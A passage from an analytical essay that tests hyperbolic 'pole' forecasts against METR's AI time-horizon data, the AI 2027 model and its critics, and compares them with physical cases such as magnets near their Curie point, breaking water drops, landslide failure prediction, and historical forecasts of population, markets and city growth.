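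| System | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 2 | Hyperbola, q = 3 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 hours | 6 hours | 5 hours | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The hyperbola with q = 3 comes closest both times. Part of its advantage arises because METR changed its task suite, which raised the newer estimates, and an exponential with a shorter doubling time would have done equally well. Still, anyone who rejected the hyperbola in August 2025 and relied on the exponential would have forecast horizons that were too short. In January 2026, Cotra allowed for some acceleration and forecast a record horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too cautious.

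METR's data can test only the first of the forecaster's three favoured dates. The curve for q = 1 had its pole on 6 November 2025, but systems released later that month had horizons of a few hours, so that curve is wrong. The curves for q = 2 and q = 3 passed 16 hours in January and March 2026 respectively. Above 16 hours, the suite cannot distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 2,000, so METR's chart could not have shown either pole even if it had been real.

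### Tests on actual research work

Evidence from outside the suite can test the other two dates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for AI agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rates rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, five months after the pole for q = 2, the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their horizon on that kind of work was not infinite.

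The hyperbola for q = 3 also fails here, even a month before its pole. For mid-October it gives a horizon of about 7,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Horizons vary by kind of task, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. But even a hundredth of 7,700 hours is 77 hours, far above what OpenAI observed.

We can estimate a rough horizon for OpenAI's tasks by putting its two success rates for each month into METR's formula, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, because success became less dependent on task length. The data cover tasks of two to eight hours, and all the values except the 2 hours 10 minutes are well below that range, so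 those three are only indicative. They do show that how fast the horizon grows can depend on the success rate chosen.

That may help to explain a disagreement about the same figures. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of task that AI can manage in real work, and that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. He is right that the level is much lower on real work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking, which most jobs lack. But a lower level would only delay an exponential, and the growth in OpenAI's horizon at 50% success is close to METR's trend.

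Evidence from 2026 supports the S-curve no better. OpenAI's success rates kept rising after the date when Ge and colleagues expected reasoning to pass its inflection point, though only a few months after it. METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining the pace of its progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of test scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though this estimate is very uncertain.

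This feedback could in principle lead to a vertical asymptote, but one increase in pace does not show that the pace will keep rising. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

### AI 2027 and doublings that keep getting shorter

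The best-known forecast with a pole in the time horizon comes from the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the model to forecast when AI would match the best human programmers, and they did so by extending METR's trend. In one version the doubling time stays constant, and in another each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The pole comes from the shrinking doubling times in the second version, not from fitting a curve to the data.

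If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all of them together take D(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10D months. With D = 4.5, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This curve is a hyperbola with a power of about 6.6. The curves of August 2025 are also hyperbolas, but they bend more sharply. Fitted to the same data, this one would have its pole in the second half of 2028.

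The forecasters gave several reasons for expecting doubling times to get shorter. METR's series already seemed to be speeding up in 2024. Going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one day to two, since someone who can organise a month's work has learned most of what a longer project needs. Their most general argument was that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have no length at which it usually fails, so its horizon would be infinite. If such a system is ever built, the horizon must pass every finite value by then, whereas an exponential is still finite at any date.

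The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the model in June 2025. He objected that the 10% figure had little justification, and that an argument for an eventual infinite horizon doesn't determine the shape of the curve before then. The horizon could grow exponentially for decades and only then start growing faster than exponentially. He also found that the model's curve fit past horizons poorly when extended backwards, and he drew six different curves through METR's points, each with a different rationale and predicted date.

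He also objected that the starting horizon hardly affects the result. The table shows how long the model takes to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Horizon at the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |
| 1 nanosecond | 221 months | 45 months |

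A system that could manage only a nanosecond of human work would be doing a month's work less than four years later. This is a serious problem for a forecast presented as starting from measured horizons, but less of a problem for hyperbolas in general. On a single hyperbola, a much lower horizon belongs to a much earlier date, when doublings took longer. The absurd result comes from lowering the horizon while leaving the current doubling time at 4.5 months, which was possible because the model treated the two as unrelated.

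Lifland replied that summer, accepting several of the criticisms and correcting the model, but he still thought faster-than-exponential growth was likely. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced the model with one in which the horizon depends on computing power and better algorithms instead of directly on the date. The new model predicted that coding would be fully automated about three years later than the original had predicted. Most of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then, so the revision did not settle the argument over the shape of the horizon curve.

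The dispute may also matter less than it seems. An exponential with a four-month doubling time would go from 16 hours to the 80,000 working hours of a 40-year career in just over 12 doublings, or about four years. Whether the curve then goes on to infinity makes no practical difference. Before then, it does matter whether each doubling takes two months, four months or a year.

### An infinite horizon without infinite ability

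The argument from a system better than people at tasks of every length does show that a time horizon can become infinite while the system remains quite ordinary. Ord makes this point in his essay on intelligence explosions using the mean time between failures, a standard measure of a machine's reliability. Suppose a machine fails in 10% of its working hours, and engineers reduce this by two percentage points a year.

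| Year | Failures per 100 hours | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 hours |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 hours |
| 2 | 6 | 17 hours |
| 3 | 4 | 25 hours |
| 4 | 2 | 50 hours |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The last column is a hyperbola with a pole in year 5, but the pole only means that the machine stops failing. A reliability of 100%, though impressive, isn't infinite in any useful sense, and the middle column shows no acceleration.

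Ord compares this with black holes. In the coordinates that physicists first used to describe them, some terms become infinite at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. These infinities come from the choice of coordinates, since in other coordinates everything at the horizon is finite, and a person falling through it would notice nothing special. But at the centre of a black hole, general relativity gives infinite values in every coordinate system. Taking the reciprocal of a quantity can remove its pole, unlike taking its logarithm, so it is worth trying before concluding that the pole means anything.

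Time horizons behave much like the mean time between failures. If a system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 50% horizon is 0.69 times the mean time between them, so halving the rate doubles the horizon. An exponential trend in METR's chart may then only mean that the rate of fatal mistakes falls by a constant percentage each month. A vertical asymptote would require that rate to reach zero by some date.

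Errors rarely disappear, but a system can still make them and have an infinite time horizon under METR's definition. For example, a system that notices and repairs its mistakes might succeed at 60% of tasks of every length. Its 50% horizon would be infinite, and it would have no 80% horizon. METR's formula could not represent such a system accurately, because for any positive β the predicted chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer.

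Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI from the results of 26 systems, and compares these estimates with the human times. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes little improvement, while extending it from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten.

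Their curve predicts results on unseen tasks better than a straight line does on all 12 scores they calculated. Most of the improvement is for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. METR's chart shows fast growth there partly because longer tasks in that range were barely harder than shorter ones.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, on a scale with no units. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. So the exponential in METR's chart corresponds to ability rising by about the same amount each year. Converting ability into the time humans need for a task turns this steady rise into an exponential, because over most of the range equal steps in difficulty multiply that time by about the same factor.

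Nobody knows whether that holds for tasks longer than 30 hours. Suppose that the difficulty of a task lasting t hours is 10 × (1 − 1/t), which approaches 10 but never reaches it, and that AI ability starts at 0 and rises by one point a year. After y years, the horizon is 10/(10 − y) hours. It is 2 hours in year 5, 10 hours in year 9 and infinite in year 10, even though ability grows linearly. This would happen if, as *AI 2027* argues, longer projects eventually need no new skills.

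Difficulty could also rise faster as tasks get longer. Projects that last months often depend on deciding what is worth doing. METR's November update tested this by asking AI systems to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. If long tasks contain much more work of this kind, horizons could flatten into an S-curve while ability keeps rising at the same pace. Plotting ability directly would avoid both illusions, but the chart would lose the hours and minutes that made METR's version easy to understand.

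## When does an asymptote in physics mark a real change of regime?

The forecaster who fitted hyperbolas to AI time horizons took the idea from phase transitions, which are changes from one state of matter to another. In physics, a curve that heads toward infinity often marks where a new kind of behaviour begins. But some phase transitions are not preceded by such a curve, and even when the curve correctly marks a transition, the measured quantity never becomes infinite.

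### Boiling water and hot iron

Boiling is an abrupt transition. At normal pressure, water at 100°C turns into steam that takes up about 1,600 times as much space. Boiling away a kilogram takes about 540 times as much heat as warming it from 99°C to 100°C. Yet between 90°C and 99°C the water expands by less than 1%, and the heat needed per degree hardly changes. While the water boils, added heat doesn't raise its temperature, so the heat needed per degree is infinite. But however precisely we measure the water's volume or the heat needed per degree before it boils, we find no rising curve to extrapolate. We can still predict the boiling point by finding the temperature at which the pressure of water vapour equals that of the air, and both pressures are finite there.

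Iron loses its magnetism in a continuous transition. It can be a permanent magnet only below 770°C, its Curie temperature, and as it warms towards that temperature its magnetism fades smoothly to zero. The quantity that diverges is the iron's response to a weak magnetic field from outside. Just above the Curie temperature, T_c, this is

response = C/(T − T_c)^γ

where T is the temperature, C is a constant and γ is a critical exponent, about 1.33 for iron. Cooling the iron from ten degrees above T_c to one degree above makes the response 21 times as strong, and cooling it to a tenth of a degree above makes it another 21 times as strong.

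The response follows the same hyperbola as the growth models, with temperature in place of time. It grows because neighbouring iron atoms tend to point the same way. Far above T_c, only small patches of atoms are aligned. The patches get larger as the iron cools towards T_c, and a weak field can turn a whole patch at once.

Boiling, the most familiar phase transition, is a poor model for a pole in a growth curve because none of water's properties diverge as it approaches the boiling point. Water does have a critical point, where the difference between liquid and vapour disappears and the fluid becomes extremely easy to compress, but this occurs at 374°C and about 218 times normal air pressure, far beyond the conditions in a kettle.

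Physicists studying iron have two advantages over forecasters of growth. They control the temperature, so they can hold the iron one degree above T_c for a week, or take it through T_c and confirm that it behaves differently on the other side. They also have a theory of critical exponents, which seem to depend on a few general features, such as the number of dimensions and the directions in which the atoms can point, and not on the material. For example, γ is about 1.24 both for fluids at their critical point and for magnets whose atoms can point only up or down. Someone who knows the exponent in advance has one fewer constant to fit and can locate the critical point more accurately.

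### The peak in a finite magnet

The response could be infinite only in an infinitely large magnet. In a finite magnet, the response is an average over a finite number of arrangements of its atoms. The weight of each arrangement changes smoothly with temperature, so the average does too. As *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* (2024) explains, finite size replaces the divergence with a peak of finite height slightly away from T_c.

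In an infinite magnet, the patches of aligned atoms would grow without limit as the temperature approached T_c, but in a real one they stop growing when they are about as wide as the magnet. The power law then fails and the response levels off. *On a trivial aspect of canonical specific heat scaling* gives this as the standard explanation of finite-size rounding.

The peak changes predictably with size. In the three-dimensional model of a magnet whose atoms point only up or down, doubling the width makes the peak about 3.9 times as high and reduces both its width and its distance from T_c to about a third. Suppose that simulated magnets 10, 20 and 40 atoms wide have their peaks at temperatures of 91, 97 and 99, in arbitrary units. The steps between them are 6 and 2, so the next ones should be 2/3, 2/9 and so on. All the steps add up to 9, which puts the critical point of an infinite magnet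 at 100, although none of the three finite magnets has a critical point itself. *Computing quantum phase transitions* (2007) describes this method as one of the most powerful for analysing simulations.

The infinite magnet is also an excellent approximation to a real one. A centimetre cube of iron is about 40 million atoms wide. By the same rule, its finite size rounds the peak only within about a billionth of a degree of T_c, and impurities blur the peak over a much wider temperature range.

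Comparing systems of different sizes can also distinguish the two kinds of transition. Finite size rounds abrupt transitions too, but according to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), the effects then typically scale with the system's volume or the area of the boundary between the two phases. If a peak grows with volume, doubling the width makes it eight times as high, rather than 3.9 times.

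A single system gives much weaker evidence. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) argues that we can never be certain from one system of fixed size that a peak would become infinite in a larger one. The power law holds only at intermediate distances from the critical point. Farther away, other effects distort it, and closer in, the system's finite size rounds it off. Yakovenko's cutoff rounds off the population curve in much the same way, but we can't compare humanity with a similar population of a different size.

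### A drop that becomes two

The divergence in a dripping tap occurs in time, which makes it closer to a growth curve, because nobody can stop time just before the pole. As a drop falls, a neck of water connects it to the tap. Surface tension squeezes the neck, and the pressure inside rises as the neck gets thinner. The higher pressure drives water out faster, which thins the neck further.

The scaling law follows from balancing two pressures. Let h be the radius of the neck, τ the time left until it breaks, σ the surface tension and ρ the density of the liquid. Surface tension produces a pressure of about σ/h. The liquid has to move a distance h in the time τ, which takes a pressure of about ρ(h/τ)². Setting the two equal gives

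h ≈ (στ²/ρ)^(1/3)

so the radius shrinks as the two-thirds power of the time left. *Surfactant-laden liquid thread breakup driven by thermal fluctuations* (2024) gives the same power for threads in which inertia matters more than viscosity. The table applies the formula to water, leaving out a constant factor not far from 1.

| Time left | Radius of the neck | Speed at which the radius shrinks |
|---|---|---|
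| 1 millisecond | 0.4 mm | 0.3 m/s |
| 1 microsecond | 4 micrometres | 3 m/s |
| 1 nanosecond | 40 nanometres | 30 m/s |

As the neck's radius goes to zero, the speed and the curvature of the surface go to infinity, but the equations fail first. *Hydrodynamic Singularities* puts their limit at a thickness of 10 to 100 nanometres, where forces between molecules begin to matter. Below that, the liquid no longer has a sharp surface. Random molecular motion can break threads as thick as a micrometre. Even a neck that breaks at a radius of one micrometre breaks only about a tenth of a microsecond before the time the formula predicts.

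The pole therefore gives the time of the break almost exactly, although the infinite speed never occurs. It also marks a real change, because one body of liquid becomes two. *Theory of Drop Formation* shows that the molecular details of the break hardly affect the flow a short distance away, so the ordinary equations can start again with two separate bodies. The paper's scaling laws have no adjustable parameters.

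A small change to the liquid can remove the pole. *Singularities in Soft Matter Systems* (2026) describes how a little dissolved polymer interrupts the breakup, because its long molecules stretch in the neck and pull back. The thread can then thin exponentially, losing a constant percentage of its radius every millisecond. It does eventually break, but later than extrapolating the earlier two-thirds law would suggest. Even simple liquids usually pass through several regimes as the neck thins, each with its own law.

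### Dating the collapse of a slope

Before a rock slope collapses, it often creeps for months or years and then speeds up. Cracks weaken the rock, the remaining rock has to carry more of the load, and new cracks form faster. In 1985 the Japanese researcher Teruki Fukuzono simulated rainfall on soil slopes in a laboratory and found a way to estimate when they would fail. The volcanologist Barry Voight later proposed a general equation for such failures, which *Multi-sensor remote sensing captures geometry and slow-to-fast sliding transition* applies to a landslide in California:

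dv/dt = Kv^α

Here v is the speed of the slope, and K and α are constants. The equation is the power law dA/dt = kA^r, with speed as the growing quantity and α as the returns exponent. If α is 2, 1/v falls to zero in a straight line, as 1/population does in Yakovenko's plot. Engineers therefore use the inverse-velocity method, in which they plot 1/v against time, extend the line to zero and read off the date.

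Suppose that radar measures these speeds on a slope:

| Day | Speed (mm per day) | 1/speed (days per mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 15 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.010 |

The first two measurements put the pole, where the extrapolated speed becomes infinite, on day 20, and the next two give the same date. But the slope will collapse before then, because it cannot move infinitely fast.

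Cabrejo-Liévano, who works for a company that makes slope radars, examined 74 collapses of mine walls in *Analysis of failures in open pit mines and consideration of the uncertainty* (2013). Half of the high walls were moving at more than about 50 mm an hour when they collapsed. The slope in the example would reach that speed four hours before the pole. About 6% were moving at less than 5 mm an hour, a speed the slope would reach 40 hours before the pole.

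He also made a forecast for each wall, using the data available at the last moment when people could still have left in time. With speeds averaged over an hour, 30% of the high walls collapsed more than three and a half hours before the forecast time, and 5% more than eight and a half hours before it. With speeds averaged over a day, these errors rose to about 12 and 21 hours. Longer averages reveal an acceleration earlier because they smooth out noise, but they lag behind the current speed. Most errors were dangerous because the wall collapsed before the forecast time.

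Assuming the wrong exponent α adds another error. In Voight's equation, the pole is D/(2^(α − 1) − 1) from now, where D is the time the speed took to double most recently. On day 10 of the example, D is 10 days, so the pole is 10 days away if α is 2, 16 days if α is 1.7, and five and a half days if α is 2.5. Lei and Sornette (2025), in *Unified failure model for landslides, rockbursts, glaciers, and volcanoes*, found that α was mostly above 1.5 and most often around 1.7, with some values well above 2. They advise against simply assuming a straight line.

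Lei and Sornette's study covers 109 events, including 49 landslides and 32 volcanic eruptions. Slopes tend to speed up in bursts separated by shorter and shorter quiet periods, so they add an oscillation to the power law, with cycles that shrink by a constant ratio as failure approaches. Their fit for Veslemannen, a mountainside in Norway that collapsed on 5 September 2019, implies that each cycle took about 43% as long as the one before. It puts the pole within 0.13 days of the collapse, while the plain power law puts it nine days too late. At Axial Seamount, an undersea volcano, the error is six days with the oscillation and almost a year without it.

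The formula with oscillations is bound to fit more closely than the plain one because it has seven constants instead of four. It still does better for most of the events after a penalty for the extra constants. However, both fits used data up to the last measurement before the failure. The figure of 0.13 days therefore measures how well the formula describes a collapse that has already happened, and is little evidence of how early anyone could have predicted it.

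### Forecasts in advance and false alarms

Many of the method's best-known successes also come from hindsight. In 1963 a landslide into the Vajont reservoir in Italy caused a flood that killed about 2,000 people. According to *Gravity-driven instabilities* (2009), Voight calculated that a straight line through the inverse speeds would have given the date more than ten days ahead. In *Towards Landslide Predictions*, Sornette, Helmstetter and colleagues got good estimates up to 20 days ahead from a friction model. *Slider-Block Friction Model for Landslides* shows that La Clapière, a much slower landslide in the French Alps, sped up over several decades, reached its peak speed in 1987 and then slowed without a catastrophic collapse.

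La Clapière matters because it accelerated and then recovered, and studies of collapses leave out such slopes. All 74 of Cabrejo-Liévano's walls failed, as did all 109 of the systems that Lei and Sornette fitted. These samples can show the error in predicted collapse dates, but not how often an acceleration ends without a collapse.

At Veslemannen, Norwegian authorities issued 16 red alarms between 2014 and 2019, and people had to leave each time, but the mountainside collapsed only after the last one. At Preonzo in Switzerland, by contrast, a warning system got people out before 210,000 cubic metres of rock fell in May 2012. Both systems relied on speed thresholds, along with expert judgement at Veslemannen, and neither needed a date for the pole. The 15 false alarms show that high speed alone is a poor sign of collapse. But an extrapolation would also have had trouble at Veslemannen, because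 the slope repeatedly sped up in late summer and autumn and then slowed again.

In *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning*, Lei and Sornette (2026) tested their formula more strictly on three past landslides, using only the data available on each day. At Preonzo, the predicted dates were widely scattered at first and narrowed around the right one only on the last day, and even then they fluctuated. At Veslemannen, they settled in the final weeks. Lei and Sornette concluded that the pole is too unstable to trigger a warning by itself, so they used it to support two statistical measures of the slope's speeds.

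The combined system would have given a red warning six days before the collapse at Preonzo, about three weeks before the one at Veslemannen and less than a day before the first collapse at Stampa, also in Norway. It would not have issued a red warning at Veslemannen in autumn 2018, although it would have stayed at orange for most of the following nine months. These results are promising, but the authors already knew that all three slopes had collapsed. They also say they use "criticality" metaphorically, so they do not treat a landslide as a phase transition in the strict sense.

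### What the successful cases share

Magnets, drops and slopes all have a known mechanism, many repeated cases, dense data close to the end and a known cutoff. Slopes meet these conditions least well, and forecasts for them are the least accurate.

Knowing the mechanism helps identify cases where extrapolation will not work. Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity*, broke synthetic samples containing different amounts of gas bubbles and tried to forecast when each would fail. The forecasts were far more accurate for the more uneven materials. A likely reason is that bubbles allow many small cracks to form and spread the damage over time, while a single crack can run straight through a uniform material. A uniform sample then resembles boiling water in that there is little to extrapolate from before the change. Cabrejo-Liévano likewise finds the inverse-velocity method unusable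 for brittle rock, at least with the radars he had.

With repeated cases, researchers can compare systems of different sizes, as physicists do with magnets. In *Universal scaling between precursory duration and event size across mechanically driven geohazards* (2026), Lei and Sornette report that the length of the acceleration before a landslide or glacier collapse is nearly proportional to the width of the part that fails. A failing section ten times as wide would give roughly ten times as much warning. The result is so far a correlation, which they consider consistent with finite-size scaling near a critical point. One referee objected that the events may have been chosen for their clear acceleration, that the starting date of each acceleration comes from the paper's own model, and that volcanoes do not fit the pattern. Another, Stefan Hergarten, liked the approach but wanted more evidence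 that the result is not an artefact.

Frequent measurements close to failure reduce the error from a wrong exponent. When the speed of a slope doubles in ten days, values of the exponent α from 1.7 to 2.5 give failure dates more than ten days apart. When it doubles in an hour, the same values give failure times about an hour apart. *When is a rock slope going to fail?* reports that forecasts are possible only after sustained acceleration begins, and that their quality depends mainly on how often and how precisely the instruments measure. World population took 48 years to double from 4 to 8 billion, so even if it still followed a power law, the same uncertainty about the exponent would move its pole by about 50 years.

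The cutoff determines how long before the pole the equation stops working. The gap is a fraction of a microsecond for a drop of water, which hardly matters, but hours for a mine wall, which can be deadly. Cabrejo-Liévano recommends clearing the area below a high wall about eight and a half hours before the forecast time if engineers use hourly speeds, and more than 21 hours before it if they use daily ones. He could calculate these margins only because he could measure dozens of other collapses.

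## Does the phase-change analogy hold for societies?

In 1909, half a century before von Foerster's group extended its population curve, the American historian Henry Adams used a rule from physical chemistry to predict the dates of future phases of history. Physicists have since made similar but more careful attempts with population, share prices and the growth of cities.

### Henry Adams and the rule of phase

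Willard Gibbs, a physicist at Yale, published his phase rule in 1876, and barely anyone noticed at the time, as Chemistry World's *150 years of Gibbs’ phase rule* recounts. The rule gives F, the number of conditions (such as temperature and pressure) that can vary independently while several phases stay in equilibrium:

F = C − P + 2

Here C is the number of chemical components and P the number of phases. Pure water has one component. When only liquid water is present, temperature and pressure can vary independently within limits, so F is 2. When water and steam are both present, the pressure fixes the temperature, so F is 1. Ice, water and steam can coexist at only one temperature and one pressure. The rule does not include time, so a chemist can use it to determine which phases can coexist but not how long each will last.

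Adams's essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" was published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He conceded that what Gibbs meant by a phase "was not the Phase of History", but he kept the idea that a substance changes phase at a critical point, and treated human thought as the substance. He replaced pressure with "attraction", the pull of nature's forces on the mind, and temperature with acceleration.

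His best-documented transition was the change from religious to mechanical thinking in the time of Galileo, which he dated to 1600. He ended the mechanical phase in 1900, when the dynamo and radium had made physics hard to picture in mechanical terms. He then assumed that the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of the speed in the phase before, as in 6, 36 and 1,296, and that each phase lasts the square root of the previous one's length in years. Since the mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, the religious phase must have lasted 90,000. An electric phase would follow until 1917, and then an "ethereal" phase, named after the medium then thought to carry light, until 1921, when thought would reach the limit of its possibilities. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

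All these dates have passed, but the calculation was unsound from the start. The square root of a length of time depends on the unit, so the same rule gives different dates in months, years, decades and centuries:

| Unit | Mechanical phase, 1600–1900 | Electric phase ends | Ethereal phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 3,600 | 1905 | 1905 |
| Years | 300 | 1917 | 1921 |
| Decades | 30 | 1955 | 1978 |
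| Centuries | 3 | 2073 | 2205 |

Adams's rule doesn't have a pole either. If time is measured in years, the next three phases after 1921 would last 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years. Phase lengths would approach one year rather than zero, so infinitely many phases would take an infinite amount of time. Adams stopped in 1921 because he could not conceive of anything beyond pure thought.

Henry Adams's evidence for acceleration was that the power available to society doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, a thousandfold increase. Steady growth of about 7% a year would produce the same increase. He also thought the curve of history resembled the curve of water turning to steam, but water doesn't follow an accelerating curve before it boils.

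Adams also considered a comparison with the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun at increasing speed, swung around it within hours and flew back out. He rejected it because the comet accelerated too slowly. But the comet illustrates how something can speed up and then slow down without a change of phase, a possibility his phases leave out. An object falling straight at a point mass would reach infinite speed in a finite time, but with a little sideways motion it reaches a finite top speed and then slows down.

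In *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, Burich (1987) reports that the historian William Jordy accused Adams of distorting science out of ignorance. Burich replies that Adams was well read in physics, owned an annotated textbook on the phase rule, and wanted to expose the weakness of deterministic history. This defence mostly concerns a later essay on the law that usable energy runs down. It may explain why Adams wrote as he did, but it doesn't show that his dates were right.

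### Johansen and Sornette's common date

Johansen and Sornette started from data instead of a rule. They used world population and output since year 0, the Dow Jones share index extended back to 1790, the S&P index since 1871, and several regional share indices since 1920. All had grown faster than exponentially.

A power law fitted with the date left free put the pole in 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P. The fit to world output gave no reliable date, but the power law described the output data satisfactorily when the date was fixed at 2040, 2050 or 2060. Output is therefore compatible with the common date of 2052 but is not independent evidence for it.

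That date comes from a formula with oscillations, like the one Lei and Sornette later used for landslides. In the population fit, each cycle is about 37% as long as the one before. If one crest comes 1,000 years before the pole, the next three come about 370, 136 and 50 years before it. The best fit put the pole in 2056, and another solution put it in 2079.

To test how stable the date was, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the population series, adding or removing a few points at the ends. Seven versions gave 2052 ± 10, a range that reflects only how much the date varies between nearly identical series. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a clearly different result. This is awkward for their account, in which growth followed the singular curve until about 1970 and then departed from it.

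The oscillations reduced the typical error to about a quarter but raised the number of constants from four to seven. The series has only four population estimates up to 1500, which have to determine more than one of its roughly three and a half cycles. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that statistical models produced the older population figures, which makes it harder to tell a real oscillation from a feature of those models.

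For the Dow, they used a still more flexible formula and accepted only fits whose constants lay in ranges suggested by earlier market crashes. They discarded most of the fits, and the best of the remaining five had its pole in 2053, close to the date for population. It also put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. To reach 100,000 on time, it would then have had to rise 2.5-fold in under three years, which has not happened.

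Johansen and Sornette explain the shared date by a feedback between population, capital and technology, which can all reach infinity at the same time. They also find that all their share indices follow a power law with p close to 1, as in Kremer's model. But they fitted the logarithms of the indices, while Kremer's p refers to population itself. If the logarithm of a quantity is C/(T − t), the quantity's growth rate is proportional to the square of its logarithm, whereas in Kremer's model the growth rate is proportional to the quantity itself. Both equations produce a singularity at a finite date, but they describe different feedbacks, so the matching exponents do not support Kremer's mechanism.

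Population growth had peaked in 1970, so Johansen and Sornette had to explain why it slowed some 80 years before the pole. They compared the slowdown to finite-size rounding in a magnet and to friction in a spinning coin, which turns faster and faster as it settles and then stops. Those 80 years are 4% of the two thousand years they studied but a much larger share of the curve, because a power law depends on the time left before the pole, which had fallen only 25-fold between year 0 and 1970. They did not calculate how early the rounding should begin, so a peak in 1930 or 2010 could also have counted as rounding.

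Sornette and a co-author returned to the question in *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (2014), which compares exponential growth with a power law that has a pole. They found that population grew faster than exponentially until the mid-1960s, then slowed, and seemed to be settling into steady growth of 1.0% a year. Growth has since slowed further, to about 0.8%. Atmospheric carbon dioxide, which they treat as a stand-in for capital and technology, kept accelerating until 1990. The two series therefore stopped accelerating about 25 years apart, which weakens the idea that they were approaching the same critical point, though it doesn't rule out a common cause.

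Different processes can also produce a similar pole. Bellina and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating population and lists of historical milestones as products of the same process. In their models, pairs of people drive population growth, and the number of people follows a hyperbola. Milestones come from combinations of any number of earlier ones, and the number of milestones per year, rather than their total, follows a hyperbola.

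Johansen and Sornette mention another apparent confirmation by Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou, whose list of 14 economic crises since the Neolithic gave a pole in 2080 ± 30. However, the gaps on that list shrink by a factor of 1.32, not 2.7 or 2.8, so only the dates agree. Four of the 14 are British crises between 1775 and 1935, while Egypt has two in more than two thousand years. The same finer division of recent history can produce a pole in lists of milestones.

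### Cities that outgrow their resources

Cities offer a better test because there are thousands of them. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues compared cities in the United States, Germany and China, and proposed that many urban quantities follow

Y = Y₀N^β

where Y is the quantity, N is the city's population and Y₀ and β are constants at a given time. As *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* summarises their findings, β is below 1 for infrastructure such as roads, about 1 for individual needs such as housing, and above 1 for results of social contact such as income and patents. Their estimates included 0.83 for road surface, 1.12 for wages and 1.27 for new patents. If one city has twice the population of another, it therefore has about 9% more wages and 21% more patents per head.

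To turn this into a growth equation, they assumed that a city spends its output on supporting its residents and on adding new ones. If we measure output by the number of new residents it could pay for, the population grows by

dN/dt = aN^β − bN

where aN^β is output and bN is upkeep. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually catches up with output, and the population levels off at a ceiling. If β is above 1, output per head keeps rising while upkeep per head stays the same.

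The pole is easiest to find by following x = N^(1 − β), which falls to zero as N goes to infinity. Substituting it into the growth equation gives dx/dt = −(β − 1)(a − bx). As long as output exceeds upkeep, x falls at an increasing speed and reaches zero after

T = ln(1 + b/g)/((β − 1)b)

where g is the population's growth rate at the start. Suppose that β is 1.15 and the city grows by 2% a year. If upkeep is negligible, the pole is 333 years away. If upkeep uses up resources that would otherwise have paid for 10% growth a year, the pole is only 119 years away, because each gain in output per head then makes a larger difference to net growth. If output starts below upkeep, the city shrinks instead.

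A real city would run short of resources before the pole unless a major innovation changed the constants in time. Bettencourt and West's group concluded that these innovations have to come at ever shorter intervals, because each cycle starts with a larger city. With β = 1.15, a city ten times as large produces 41% more per head. If upkeep is negligible and nothing else differs, the larger city reaches its pole in 29% less time.

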